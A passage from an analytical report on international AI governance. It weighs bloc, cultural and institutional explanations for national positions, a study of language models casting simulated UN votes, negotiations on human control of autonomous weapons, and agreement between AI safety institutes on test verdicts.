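The United States and China are a useful test because every theory of blocs places them on opposite sides. Excluding the two resolutions of 2024, they took opposite positions on the Paris statement, the scientific panel and, going by Mills's account of China's position, the Russian draft. Both signed in New Delhi, and both were absent from the two calls on frontier models. If shared absences count as agreement, the United States agreed with China on three texts out of six, and with the United Kingdom on three of the five for which both positions are clear. Without shared absences, it agreed with China on one text out of four and with the United Kingdom on two out of four. This pattern doesn't fit two firm blocs, although with so few texts, one different decision would change it.

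The values view fits the Russian draft best and the scientific panel worst, since nearly every democracy that voted on the panel was on the same side as China. The United States also went from drafting the first UN resolution on AI to opposing the UN's panel of scientists in under two years, with a presidential election in between. This counts against the values view, which implies that a change of party should matter little.

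Weymouth's theory of techno-blocs is harder to test here because it allows bloc members to sign vague texts with their rivals. It may help explain who was missing from the Call for Control. The United States and China account for roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to Tanner and colleagues' description of the UN panel's report. They would therefore have the most to lose if outsiders could verify what their developers do. This gives them a common interest against everyone else, which a theory of rival blocs would not predict.

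Most of the table is consistent with overlapping groups. Canada signed with China in Paris in 2025 but without China in 2026. Kazakhstan joined the Call for Control while belonging to both the American and the Chinese technology groups. The signatories also do little to exclude others. The Call for Control is open to every country, and the governments behind the Paris Call plan to put evaluation tools and results in a repository anyone can use.

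The Russian draft is the main exception, and the full Assembly is due to take it up in December 2026. If the 47 countries that abstained do so again, the third view will look stronger. If most of them instead vote for or against the draft, and the same countries keep voting together on later AI texts that Russia did not write, the case for two camps will be much stronger.

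## Does culture explain the differences?

Culture is an attractive explanation for lasting differences in AI policy because the values people grow up with usually change slowly, whereas governments can change how they vote within weeks. On this account, governments read principles such as fairness and human oversight differently because their societies have different ideas about what people owe one another. Anu Bradford's explanation starts instead from political institutions. If culture is what matters, a democracy and a dictatorship with a common heritage should read the principles in much the same way, and two democracies with different heritages should read them differently.

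### The case for culture

Writers who ground AI ethics in a particular tradition often complain that the international texts treat liberal ideas as universal. Liberal ethics starts with individuals and their rights, while Confucian ethics starts with relationships, such as those between parents and children, and the duties that come with each role. Ubuntu, a body of southern African thought, holds that a person becomes a person through other people, so harm to a community is also harm to its members. Many Muslim writers ask whether a technology serves the purposes of Islamic law, which scholars usually list as protecting faith, life, intellect, family and property.

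If a hospital's AI system recommended ending treatment for an 80-year-old woman, writers in all four traditions could agree that a human must decide. A liberal would probably want the patient to get the explanation and make the final decision. A Confucian might give her children a formal role, an Ubuntu thinker might involve a wider group, and a Muslim ethicist might first ask whether the system gives enough weight to the duty to preserve life. Each approach would require different hospital rules, though all would count as human oversight.

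The main objection to cultural explanations is that people in any society follow different traditions, and each tradition can support conflicting views. Confucian texts praise respect for rulers but also tell ministers to correct a ruler who goes wrong, so both censors and dissidents can quote them. South Korea, Taiwan and mainland China share much of this heritage but have very different laws on political speech. Governments also choose which values to promote. China's "core socialist values", for example, are a list drawn up by the Communist Party, not a summary of what Chinese people believe.

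Defenders of the cultural account can fairly reply that it only requires societies to differ on average, which makes the claim testable.

### Forty million decisions about driverless cars

The largest test of this kind is an online game called the Moral Machine. As Awad, Dsouza and colleagues report in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), the game collected 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. Players see a driverless car that is about to crash and choose whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another.

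Each session has 13 accidents. One is entirely random, and the other 12 are split evenly among six contrasts: men or women, young or old, fit or less fit, high or low social status, humans or pets, and more or fewer lives. The program also varies whether the car has to swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Varying these features at random lets the researchers estimate the effect of each separately, as a difference between two probabilities. For age, players spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%, a difference of 0.49 before rounding.

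The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Nearly 493,000 players also answered questions about themselves, and grouping them by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion did not reverse any of the nine preferences.

Awad and colleagues looked for cultural differences by scoring the 130 countries with at least 100 players on each of nine preferences. They put the scores on a common scale and used a program to group similar countries, which produced three clusters.

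| Cluster | Some of its members | How its players differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America, many European countries | Closer to the middle on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for the young, women, the fit and people of high status; weaker preference for humans over pets |

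The clusters differ mostly in how strongly players held a preference, not in its direction. Players in all three favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, to about the same extent. The same clusters appeared among players who used the pictures without opening the written descriptions, so translation probably didn't create them.

Countries that are culturally closer to the United States, according to the World Values Survey, also tended to give answers more similar to American ones. The correlation was 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the countries' ranking. But players in richer countries with stronger legal systems were also harsher on jaywalkers, and players in more unequal countries favoured people of high status more. Apparent cultural preferences may therefore partly result from living under certain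 institutions.

The sample is a more serious problem. People chose to play, so they don't represent their countries, as Awad and colleagues acknowledge. Some countries barely passed the threshold of 100 players, while the largest had 448,125. If 101 people each finish one session, they judge about 200 accidents that pit younger people against older people, and the margin of error on the country's age score is more than ten percentage points either way. A post on a popular local website could shift the position of a country with so few players.

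The scenarios are also artificial. The game shows players exactly who will die, which no real car could know. Players can't answer that age should make no difference, so a player with no view still has to choose who dies. Putting the nine scores on a common scale also gives each preference equal weight in the clustering, even one on which countries hardly differ.

Even if the clusters are real, they are a poor guide to AI policy. Spain is in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, but both apply the EU's AI Act. Japan and Pakistan share a cluster, but Japan belongs to Pax Silica and Pakistan helped found WAICO. Governments also don't necessarily turn popular preferences into rules. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that driverless cars must not distinguish between people by age, although sparing the young was one of the strongest preferences in the game.

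### What people say about regulating AI

Ordinary surveys have better samples and ask about subjects closer to policy. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each. It found that 70% thought AI regulation was necessary. Support ranged from 48% in India, the only country without a majority, to 86% in Finland. International law was the most popular form of regulation, and at least 60% of people in every country supported it.

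People seem to agree on transparency too. In spring 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether products that use AI should have to disclose it, and 79% said yes. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, finds that view in all 30 countries.

These answers have the same weakness as the principles that governments share, because two people who both want regulation may want opposite rules. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 83% of people knew of no law or policy on AI in their own country. India shows how much a question's wording matters. When Ipsos and Google asked people to choose between advancing science through AI and protecting industries through regulation, only 41% across all the countries chose regulation, but 54% in India did. Indians therefore appear least interested in regulation in the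 first survey and among the most interested in the second.

Even the overall attitude toward AI that a survey finds depends on the question. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center study of 25 countries, found that in the typical country 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 16% were more excited than concerned. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup's own account, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), also reports high levels of worry in Western countries.

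### Region, political system or income?

Ipsos also asked whether people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. The answers vary widely, which makes them useful for comparing explanations.

| Group of countries | Lowest trust | Highest trust |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia (4) | Thailand, 70% | Singapore, 81% |
| Latin America (6) | Brazil, 48% | Chile and Mexico, 67% |
| Continental Europe (10) | Hungary, 33% | Poland, 61% |
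| Mainly English-speaking (5) | United States, 31% | Ireland, 49% |
| Japan and South Korea | Japan, 32% | South Korea, 46% |

Region clearly matters, since the four Southeast Asian countries have the four highest figures of the 30 countries. It is less clear that culture is the reason. Japan and Singapore are both rich Asian countries with some Confucian heritage, but they are 49 points apart, and Japan is almost level with the United States. Hungary and Poland are both formerly communist EU members under the same AI Act, but they are 28 points apart.

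Political systems don't explain the pattern well either. Gillespie and colleagues found that most people in China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had at least moderate confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest, but so did most people in India and Norway. The figures for autocracies may also be too high, because people there have reason to be careful about criticising the government to a stranger.

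People in richer countries trust AI less, but income itself does not seem to be the reason. Gillespie and colleagues report that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Within countries, however, the relationship seems to run the other way, since people with high incomes were about twice as likely to trust AI as people with low incomes.

Part of the gap between countries may come from the samples. Online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are younger, more urban and better educated, and Stanford HAI gives Nigeria as an example. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for age and education, but those controls don't cover every difference between people who are online and people who aren't. In Pew's surveys, which used face-to-face interviews in most of the poorer countries, concern about AI didn't follow national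 income closely. The share who were mainly concerned was 50% in the United States and 48% in Brazil, but 19% in India and 16% in South Korea.

Opinions also vary widely within countries. Poushter and colleagues found that 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. In Israel, 46% of adults under 35 were more excited than concerned about AI, compared with 15% of those aged 50 or over. Opinions can also change quickly. The share of Indians who said AI products made them nervous rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, and the share of Brazilians worried about AI rose from half to three-quarters between 2022 and 2024. Deep cultural values can't have changed that much in a year or two, although they may affect how people react to news about AI.

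Politics may explain more than culture does about which foreign powers people trust. In the typical country in Pew's 2025 survey, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. People who viewed a power favourably were more likely to trust it on AI, so the answers partly reflect its popularity. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) reports that in Pew's 2026 survey of 37 countries, people in many countries trusted China more than either the United States or the EU, including in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Because Pew changed its list of countries, the two surveys don't show by themselves that trust in China rose.

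*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that the same survey found pessimism about jobs and economic inequality across cultures.

### Do AI models vote like their home countries?

Culture might also spread through the models. If a language model absorbs the outlook of the country where its developer is based, a government that imports the model also imports some of that outlook. Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, tested a version of this idea by having three American models and one Chinese model cast simulated United Nations votes.

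Chupilkin gave each model the texts of 5,555 resolutions that the General Assembly adopted with some disagreement among members between 1946 and 2025. Each model was told to judge only the content, not to represent any country, and to answer with one word: support, abstain or oppose. Chupilkin then compared the answers with how governments had voted.

The simpler comparison counts a no as −1, an abstention as 0 and a yes as 1. For N resolutions, the agreement score between model m and country c is:

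S = 1 − Σ(m − c)² ÷ 4N

A model and a government score 1 on a resolution if they vote the same way, 0.75 if one votes yes and the other abstains, and 0 if one votes yes and the other votes no. Suppose a model votes yes on four resolutions, while a government votes yes on two, abstains on one and votes no on one. Their average score is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.69. But a model that votes yes on every resolution will seem close to any government that usually votes yes.

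The second method tries to correct for this by placing every country and model on a single line. It assumes that the appeal of a resolution to a voter is:

Z = βθ + ε

Here θ is the voter's position on the line in a given year, β is how sharply the resolution separates voters at the two ends, and ε is chance. Two cut-off points for each resolution turn Z into a yes, an abstention or a no. If nearly everyone supports a resolution wherever they are on the line, β is close to zero and the vote hardly affects anyone's estimated position. Resolutions that are voted on year after year keep the line comparable over time.

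The table uses this method for the years since 2001 and compares the models only with the five permanent members of the Security Council. The third column covers 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed but China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported.

| Model | Supported, of all 5,555 | Supported, of the 2,104 | Nearest permanent member | Distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
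| GPT-5 | 97.3% | 96.1% | Russia (0.25) | 2.41 |
| Gemini | 88.5% | 83.4% | Russia (0.14) | 2.27 |
| Claude Sonnet | 77.8% | 65.2% | Russia (0.18) | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 37.8% | 36.1% | France (0.41) | 1.46 |

All four models, including the three that American companies built, are farthest from the United States. The three American models are closest to Russia, and DeepSeek, the Chinese model, is closest to France. On the simpler agreement score, the American models are closest to China, while DeepSeek agrees least with China.

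This doesn't mean that GPT-5 has Russian politics. Like the other three models, it supported almost everything, and it was slightly less likely to support the resolutions that the United States opposed than resolutions overall. The models end up far from the United States mainly because the American government votes no so often, not because they are especially likely to support the texts it opposes. A high rate of support isn't unusual, since Mexico's government supported 92.6% of the resolutions.

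The kind of text matters too. The Assembly had adopted every resolution in the set, and many open with aims that few people reject. For instance, all four models supported a 2020 resolution on the right to food, which 187 countries voted for and only two voted against. The United States was one of the two, but a government that votes no on such a text may be objecting to its clauses on trade or technology transfer, not to feeding people. Chupilkin suggests that the models may respond to the general principles, while governments judge the whole text in light of their interests.

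Chupilkin also used a single English prompt and took one answer per resolution. A prompt in Chinese, or one that assigned the model a country, might produce different votes. The study is good evidence against assuming that a model shares its home government's foreign policy. It is weaker evidence about culture, because a government's vote at the UN may not reflect what its people think. An American model's votes could reflect American ideas about hunger and human rights and still differ from the US government's.

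### How much is left for culture

Governments often depart from public opinion on AI. In a 2025 survey of all 50 American states reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of people feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27% feared that it would go too far. The first group was larger in every state, but the Trump administration has pursued deregulation. President Trump has also rejected global control of AI, although a clear majority of Americans surveyed by Gillespie and colleagues supported international law on it. If culture determined how the United States interprets the principles, federal policy would probably be closer to public opinion.

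Institutions seem to explain more than culture does. The EU's AI Act applies both in Germany, where people are among the most likely to trust the EU to regulate AI, and in Greece, where they are among the least. Institutions also appear to affect public opinion. When Gillespie and colleagues compared possible influences on trust in AI, the strongest by far was whether people thought existing safeguards were adequate and had confidence in the organisations that develop and use AI. On a common scale, its effect was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. But people who are trusting in general may approve of both AI and the authorities, so better laws may raise trust less than this figure suggests. The researchers also didn't include a measure of culture, and confidence in institutions may itself be partly cultural.

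A country's interests explain some choices that its culture and institutions cannot. Kazakhstan, for example, is a member of both Pax Silica and WAICO, and the moral outlook of its people is unlikely to be the reason.

Culture probably has a modest effect on national AI policy overall and a larger one on particular subjects. The Moral Machine suggests that culture affects how much weight people give to age and status, so it could matter a good deal for rules on medical decisions, care for the elderly or the role of relatives. At present, governments disagree more about procurement terms, safety tests, labels and exports, where a country's laws, industries and current leaders predict its position better than culture does.

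## Human control of weapons as a test among allies

People in very different cultures dislike autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites Ipsos polling that found broad opposition to fully autonomous weapons across 28 countries. In an October 2026 survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94% of British respondents wanted a treaty to control AI weapons.

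Governments also agree that people should stay in control of weapons, but not on whether to make this a legal requirement. When the United Nations voted that month on whether to start negotiations, the United States voted no, along with Russia and North Korea. None of its NATO allies voted no. The dispute is therefore a good test of any theory that expects democracies, or partners in a technology coalition, to take the same side.

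### Three wordings and ten drones

Article 36, a British campaign group, began calling for "meaningful human control" in 2013. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has since adopted the phrase, including in *Autonomous weapons* (2026). Governments have never agreed on what makes control meaningful. On a strict reading, a person has to approve each target. On a looser reading, closer to the ICRC's, a person can set limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, provided its behaviour is predictable. The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

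The US Department of Defense prefers the term "human judgment" to "human control". Its Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgement can come much earlier than control. A commander who understands a weapon and decides that launching it is lawful has exercised judgement, even if nobody watches what the weapon does next.

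In papers for the UN talks in 2018 and 2022, China described an unacceptable autonomous weapon, which it would ban, as one that is lethal, carries out its whole task without human intervention, can't be stopped once started, kills regardless of the target or circumstances, and learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. China seems to require all five features together. Few armies would want such a weapon, since it could attack their own troops. China considers a highly autonomous weapon acceptable if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war.

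Suppose an army sends ten drones over a 400-square-kilometre farming district for eight hours. Their software looks for mobile radars and attacks any it recognises without human approval. An operator can recall all ten by radio, and the software doesn't learn during the flight.

| Wording | Would it permit the drones? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, strict reading | No | Nobody approves the individual strikes |
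| Meaningful human control, looser reading | Probably not, unless the army cuts the area and flying time | The commander can't foresee who will be near a radar eight hours later |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes, after tests, a legal review and any senior approval required | The commander used judgement in deciding to launch |
| China's five features | Yes | The drones can be recalled, don't learn and choose between targets |

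If the enemy jams the radio, nobody can recall the drones, so they no longer meet China's conditions for an acceptable weapon. But they still lack two of the features of an unacceptable one, so they fit neither of China's categories.

The strictest wording isn't always the safest either. The army could satisfy it by giving an operator four seconds to approve each strike, leaving her little choice but to trust the software. A commander who spent a day studying the district before launch might protect the farmers better.

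A UN expert group tried to bridge these positions and adopted a common set of elements by consensus in September 2026. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, recorded that delegates were using both "meaningful human control" and a rival formula, context-appropriate human judgement and control. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that the elements exclude attacks in which a person has chosen the specific target and the moment. The ten drones would therefore be covered. Under the elements, armies should keep such weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, area and flying time, and be able to switch them off where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily.

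The ICRC objected that the group had mostly restated general principles without agreeing on what to prohibit. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons had broad support but did not make it into the final text.

### Support shrinks as the demand grows

The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The table combines figures on the first vote from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*, figures from the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and the results for 2024 and 2026. The First Committee is the Assembly's disarmament committee and includes every member state.

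| Year | What the resolution asked for | Yes–no–abstain | Some of the positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on governments' views | 164–5–8 (committee) | India and Russia against; China, Israel, North Korea and Türkiye abstained |
| 2024 | Informal consultations | 166–3–15 (Assembly) | Russia against |
| 2025 | Finished elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | 164–6–7 (Assembly) | India in favour |
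| 2026 | An advance to negotiations on an instrument | 163–5–9 (committee) | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States against; China abstained |

The total hardly changed while the request became much stronger, which suggests that most governments want negotiations. But some of the opponents changed. The United States supported the 2023 text and opposed the 2026 one. A new president had taken office, but the Biden administration had not wanted a treaty either, so the tougher wording probably explains part of the change. India switched from no in 2023 to yes in 2025. In *India's Explanation of Vote* (Government of India, 2025), its diplomats acknowledged the sponsors' efforts to meet their concerns but still wanted a balance between "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", so India's yes was not a promise to accept strict rules.

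An "instrument" can also be voluntary, and fewer states support a binding one. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports the campaign's count from halfway through the November conference in Geneva. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. About a dozen governments backed a one-year deadline. The count is lower than 163 partly because only 128 states belong to the convention that met in Geneva.

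Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that have at some point favoured a binding instrument in general. By September, only 76 had said they would negotiate on the basis of the draft elements.

The Assembly has been more divided over nuclear weapons. In autumn 2025 Mexico and other countries proposed a resolution on keeping nuclear weapons under human control as armed forces adopt AI. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports their concern that technical faults in AI could lead to accidental use. The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted no. The United States opposed the text even though it had accepted the principle in 2022, when it promised, together with Britain and France, to keep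 humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

### Six days in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the one that bans blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that join it. But the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can prevent the others from starting to write a new protocol.

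Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama arrived at the review conference on 16 November wanting 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days a year and a draft by 2028.

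The United States submitted a paper on 4 November in favour of a voluntary text, arguing that governments could update it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also said that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under its plan, experts would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report, also lists Israel among the arms producers that opposed binding rules.

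Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and it also raised procedural objections. Before the conference, diplomats expected Russia to challenge the practice of letting observers such as the EU speak, according to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026). Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday, and the conference ended without adopting one.

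Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main text grew weaker. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday, supporters of a treaty offered a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. By about two in the morning, the promise of a treaty was gone from the draft, but the instruction for the experts to "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions remained. Russia reportedly objected to both. Its head of delegation is said to have told others that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

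Løvold publishes through Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the final document does not name the states that objected. But Reuters also reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

The parties adopted a mandate for experts to meet for ten days a year and "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding in advance whether it will be binding. The experts will report in 2028 and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a protocol. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate a "significant step forward". Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Beatrice Fihn of Lex International calling it "pushing the can down the road". It is at least a small step forward, because the 2023 mandate covered only elements of a text, and this one covers the text itself.

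Russia and the United States kept their veto, but Washington did not get a text that was voluntary from the start, or three more years to write it. Løvold's conclusion that both countries got what they wanted is therefore only partly right. The choice of verb may matter little if the experts produce a complete text by 2028, but Russia can use the consensus rule again then to block it.

### What China and the European allies said

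In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that it favours negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and that the CCW is the right forum. This lets Beijing endorse a treaty in principle while putting off the talks, and its abstention a year later fits this position well. Given China's narrow definition, a treaty on its terms might ban almost nothing that armies now use.

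The European members of NATO did not speak with one voice:

- Belgium co-sponsored the one-year proposal. It warned in October that failure would "significantly weaken" confidence in the CCW.
- Norway asked for a strong mandate to negotiate "prohibitions and regulations".
- The Netherlands chaired the expert group that produced the elements.
- Türkiye told that group, according to United Nations transcripts, that the elements were a "solid basis" for work under a future mandate. It did not say that the result should be binding.
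- France and Germany have since 2022 backed a two-part approach that would ban weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest.
- Britain argued for years that existing law was enough.

The allies therefore range from Belgium, which wanted a treaty within a year, to governments that share some of Washington's doubts, but none of them voted with Washington in October.

### Voluntary texts on military AI

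The disagreement extends beyond treaties. In 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states, including most of NATO, had endorsed by late 2024. These states promise to test their systems, train the people who use them and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that sentence before other governments signed. Austria and Belgium endorsed the declaration but still asked for a binding protocol in 2026, so they evidently regard voluntary rules as a first step toward binding ones.

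A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has gradually lost the support of the largest powers. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, supported its first statement in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the next one, in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. The text contained 20 principles and no legal obligations, so fear of a binding treaty can't fully explain why the United States did not sign. That choice resembles its refusal to sign the Paris statement on civilian AI a year earlier.

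### What Trump and Xi said about human control

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same month as the Geneva conference. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

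The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that neither government had put this in a written statement.

China's version refers to AI in general and repeats what Beijing already says about acceptable weapons, so China concedes nothing new. Bessent's version is specifically about military decisions, but it uses "involved", a weaker word than "control" that also covers the commander who launched the ten drones.

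Xi and President Biden reached a firmer result in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their accounts of the meeting, so each can quote it back to the other. Neither could easily do this with Bessent's version, though it may still be useful as a starting point for the wider US–China dialogue on AI risks.

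### Fighting together under different rules

Allies don't need identical laws to fight together, but shared software makes the differences harder to manage. Suppose Belgium ratifies a protocol that requires a person to approve every strike, and the United States does not. An American unit flies ten drones that can strike without that approval, and data from a Belgian radar guides their search. Belgian lawyers would have to decide whether supplying the data counts as helping with an attack that Belgium could not lawfully carry out. If a Belgian general commanded the force, the lawyers would also have to decide whether the general could order the launch.

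NATO has dealt with a similar problem over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Most NATO members belong to the 2008 treaty that bans these weapons, but the United States does not. The treaty lets its members take part in operations with countries that use cluster munitions, but members may not use them themselves or expressly request their use when they alone choose the munition. A future protocol on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause.

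The precedent works less well for software. An officer can see whether an aircraft is carrying cluster bombs, but the same targeting program can run with or without human approval, and an update could quickly change the setting. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, an American program that uses AI to help staff find targets and plan operations. The alliance therefore already has shared software that members could use under different national rules.

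Commanders could apply the strictest member's rule to everyone, which is simple but lets one country slow down the rest. They could also give each country only the tasks its own law allows, as they did in Afghanistan, where many governments restricted what their troops could do. Dividing tasks this way becomes difficult when several countries' sensors and weapons are connected to one system that reacts within seconds.

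In 2021, NATO allies adopted six principles of responsible use that partly address human control of weapons: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability requires "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Traceability could be the most useful in a coalition, because allies could use good records to establish which country's officer approved a strike and on what information.

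The principles don't settle who must approve one. The lawfulness principle requires following national as well as international law, so Belgium and the United States could both comply while applying opposite rules to the ten drones. The word "appropriate" gives each of them the same freedom as the American directive does. NATO has in effect agreed on what its engineers should build and left each government to decide when its soldiers may use it.

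### Does military power predict positions better than political system?

A country's political system is a poor predictor of how it voted in October 2026. Of the five governments that voted no, Israel and the United States are democracies and the other three are dictatorships. Military power is a better predictor, since four of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no, counting Israel, which has never confirmed that it has such weapons. Among the other 184 UN members, only Belarus voted no, and it depends on Russia for its security.

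But power doesn't explain everything. China abstained, and France and Britain did not vote no. Pakistan has nuclear weapons too, yet it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, perhaps because it expects India to be better at building them. A government's position seems to depend on whether it believes it would gain more from having such weapons than from denying them to its rivals. That belief can change. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, although they were still democracies and in NATO. Governments that now support a protocol could also change their minds if they felt threatened.

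Power also does not explain why the United States and India changed their votes within three years, since neither became much stronger or weaker. It predicts which governments will resist a binding rule better than it predicts how they will vote on a particular text.

Membership in a technology coalition predicts a country's position here even less well. Of the 24 signatories of Pax Silica, only the United States and Israel voted no. Among WAICO's members, Russia refused to negotiate, China wants to wait, and Pakistan wants a ban.

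## What different readings do to AI safety work among partners

Partners should find it easier to share the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities than to share rules on weapons, because no army has to give anything up and the engineers often use the same software. Ten governments have tried sharing this work since November 2024 through a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks.

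For joint work to make anyone safer, partners have to agree on what to test, decide which results are too dangerous, share models and findings, believe each other's findings and then act on them. Different readings of the safety principle can stop the work at any of these stages, as can secrecy, lack of money or an election.

### One model, 100 answers and two verdicts

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, have both endorsed the principle that AI should pose no unreasonable safety risk. Their institutes ask the same model the same 100 questions about drugs and poisons, and each institute flags the answers it considers harmful.

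| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| A passes | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 80 of the 100 answers, which sounds respectable. But both pass most of the answers, so they would often agree even if they flagged answers at random. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. A flags 25% of the answers and B flags 15%. If their choices were unrelated, both would flag 0.25 × 0.15, or 3.75%, and both would pass 0.75 × 0.85, or 63.75%. Chance alone would therefore produce agreement on 67.5%. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

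κ = (0.80 − 0.675) ÷ (1 − 0.675) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For a rough comparison, *IndicSafe* (2026), a study of model safety in South Asian languages, compared labels from OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of bilingual annotators and found an average kappa of 0.64. Kappa depends partly on how common harmful answers are, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but 0.38 would be a poor result for two partners who say they share a principle.

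Careless mistakes probably don't explain the 20 disagreements. If they were slips that could go either way, a split as lopsided as 15 to 5 would happen only about 4% of the time. A seems to be stricter than B, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a country that was merely stricter would flag everything B flags, and A passes five of those answers. Perhaps A flags any detailed description of a poison, while B flags only advice that would help a poisoner more than a library book would.

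Now suppose both countries block any model if more than 20% of its answers are harmful. A blocks the model and B approves it, although they used the same questions and threshold. Negotiating a different threshold wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because they are counting different things.

### Ten governments and three joint tests

The network's founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair. According to the 2024 launch fact sheet from NIST, the American standards agency that houses the US institute, they agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. Nobody is likely to object to these qualities, so they leave about as much open to interpretation as the OECD's principles do.

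The network's practical plans were more ambitious. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), members said they would work on common ways to test advanced models and to interpret the results.

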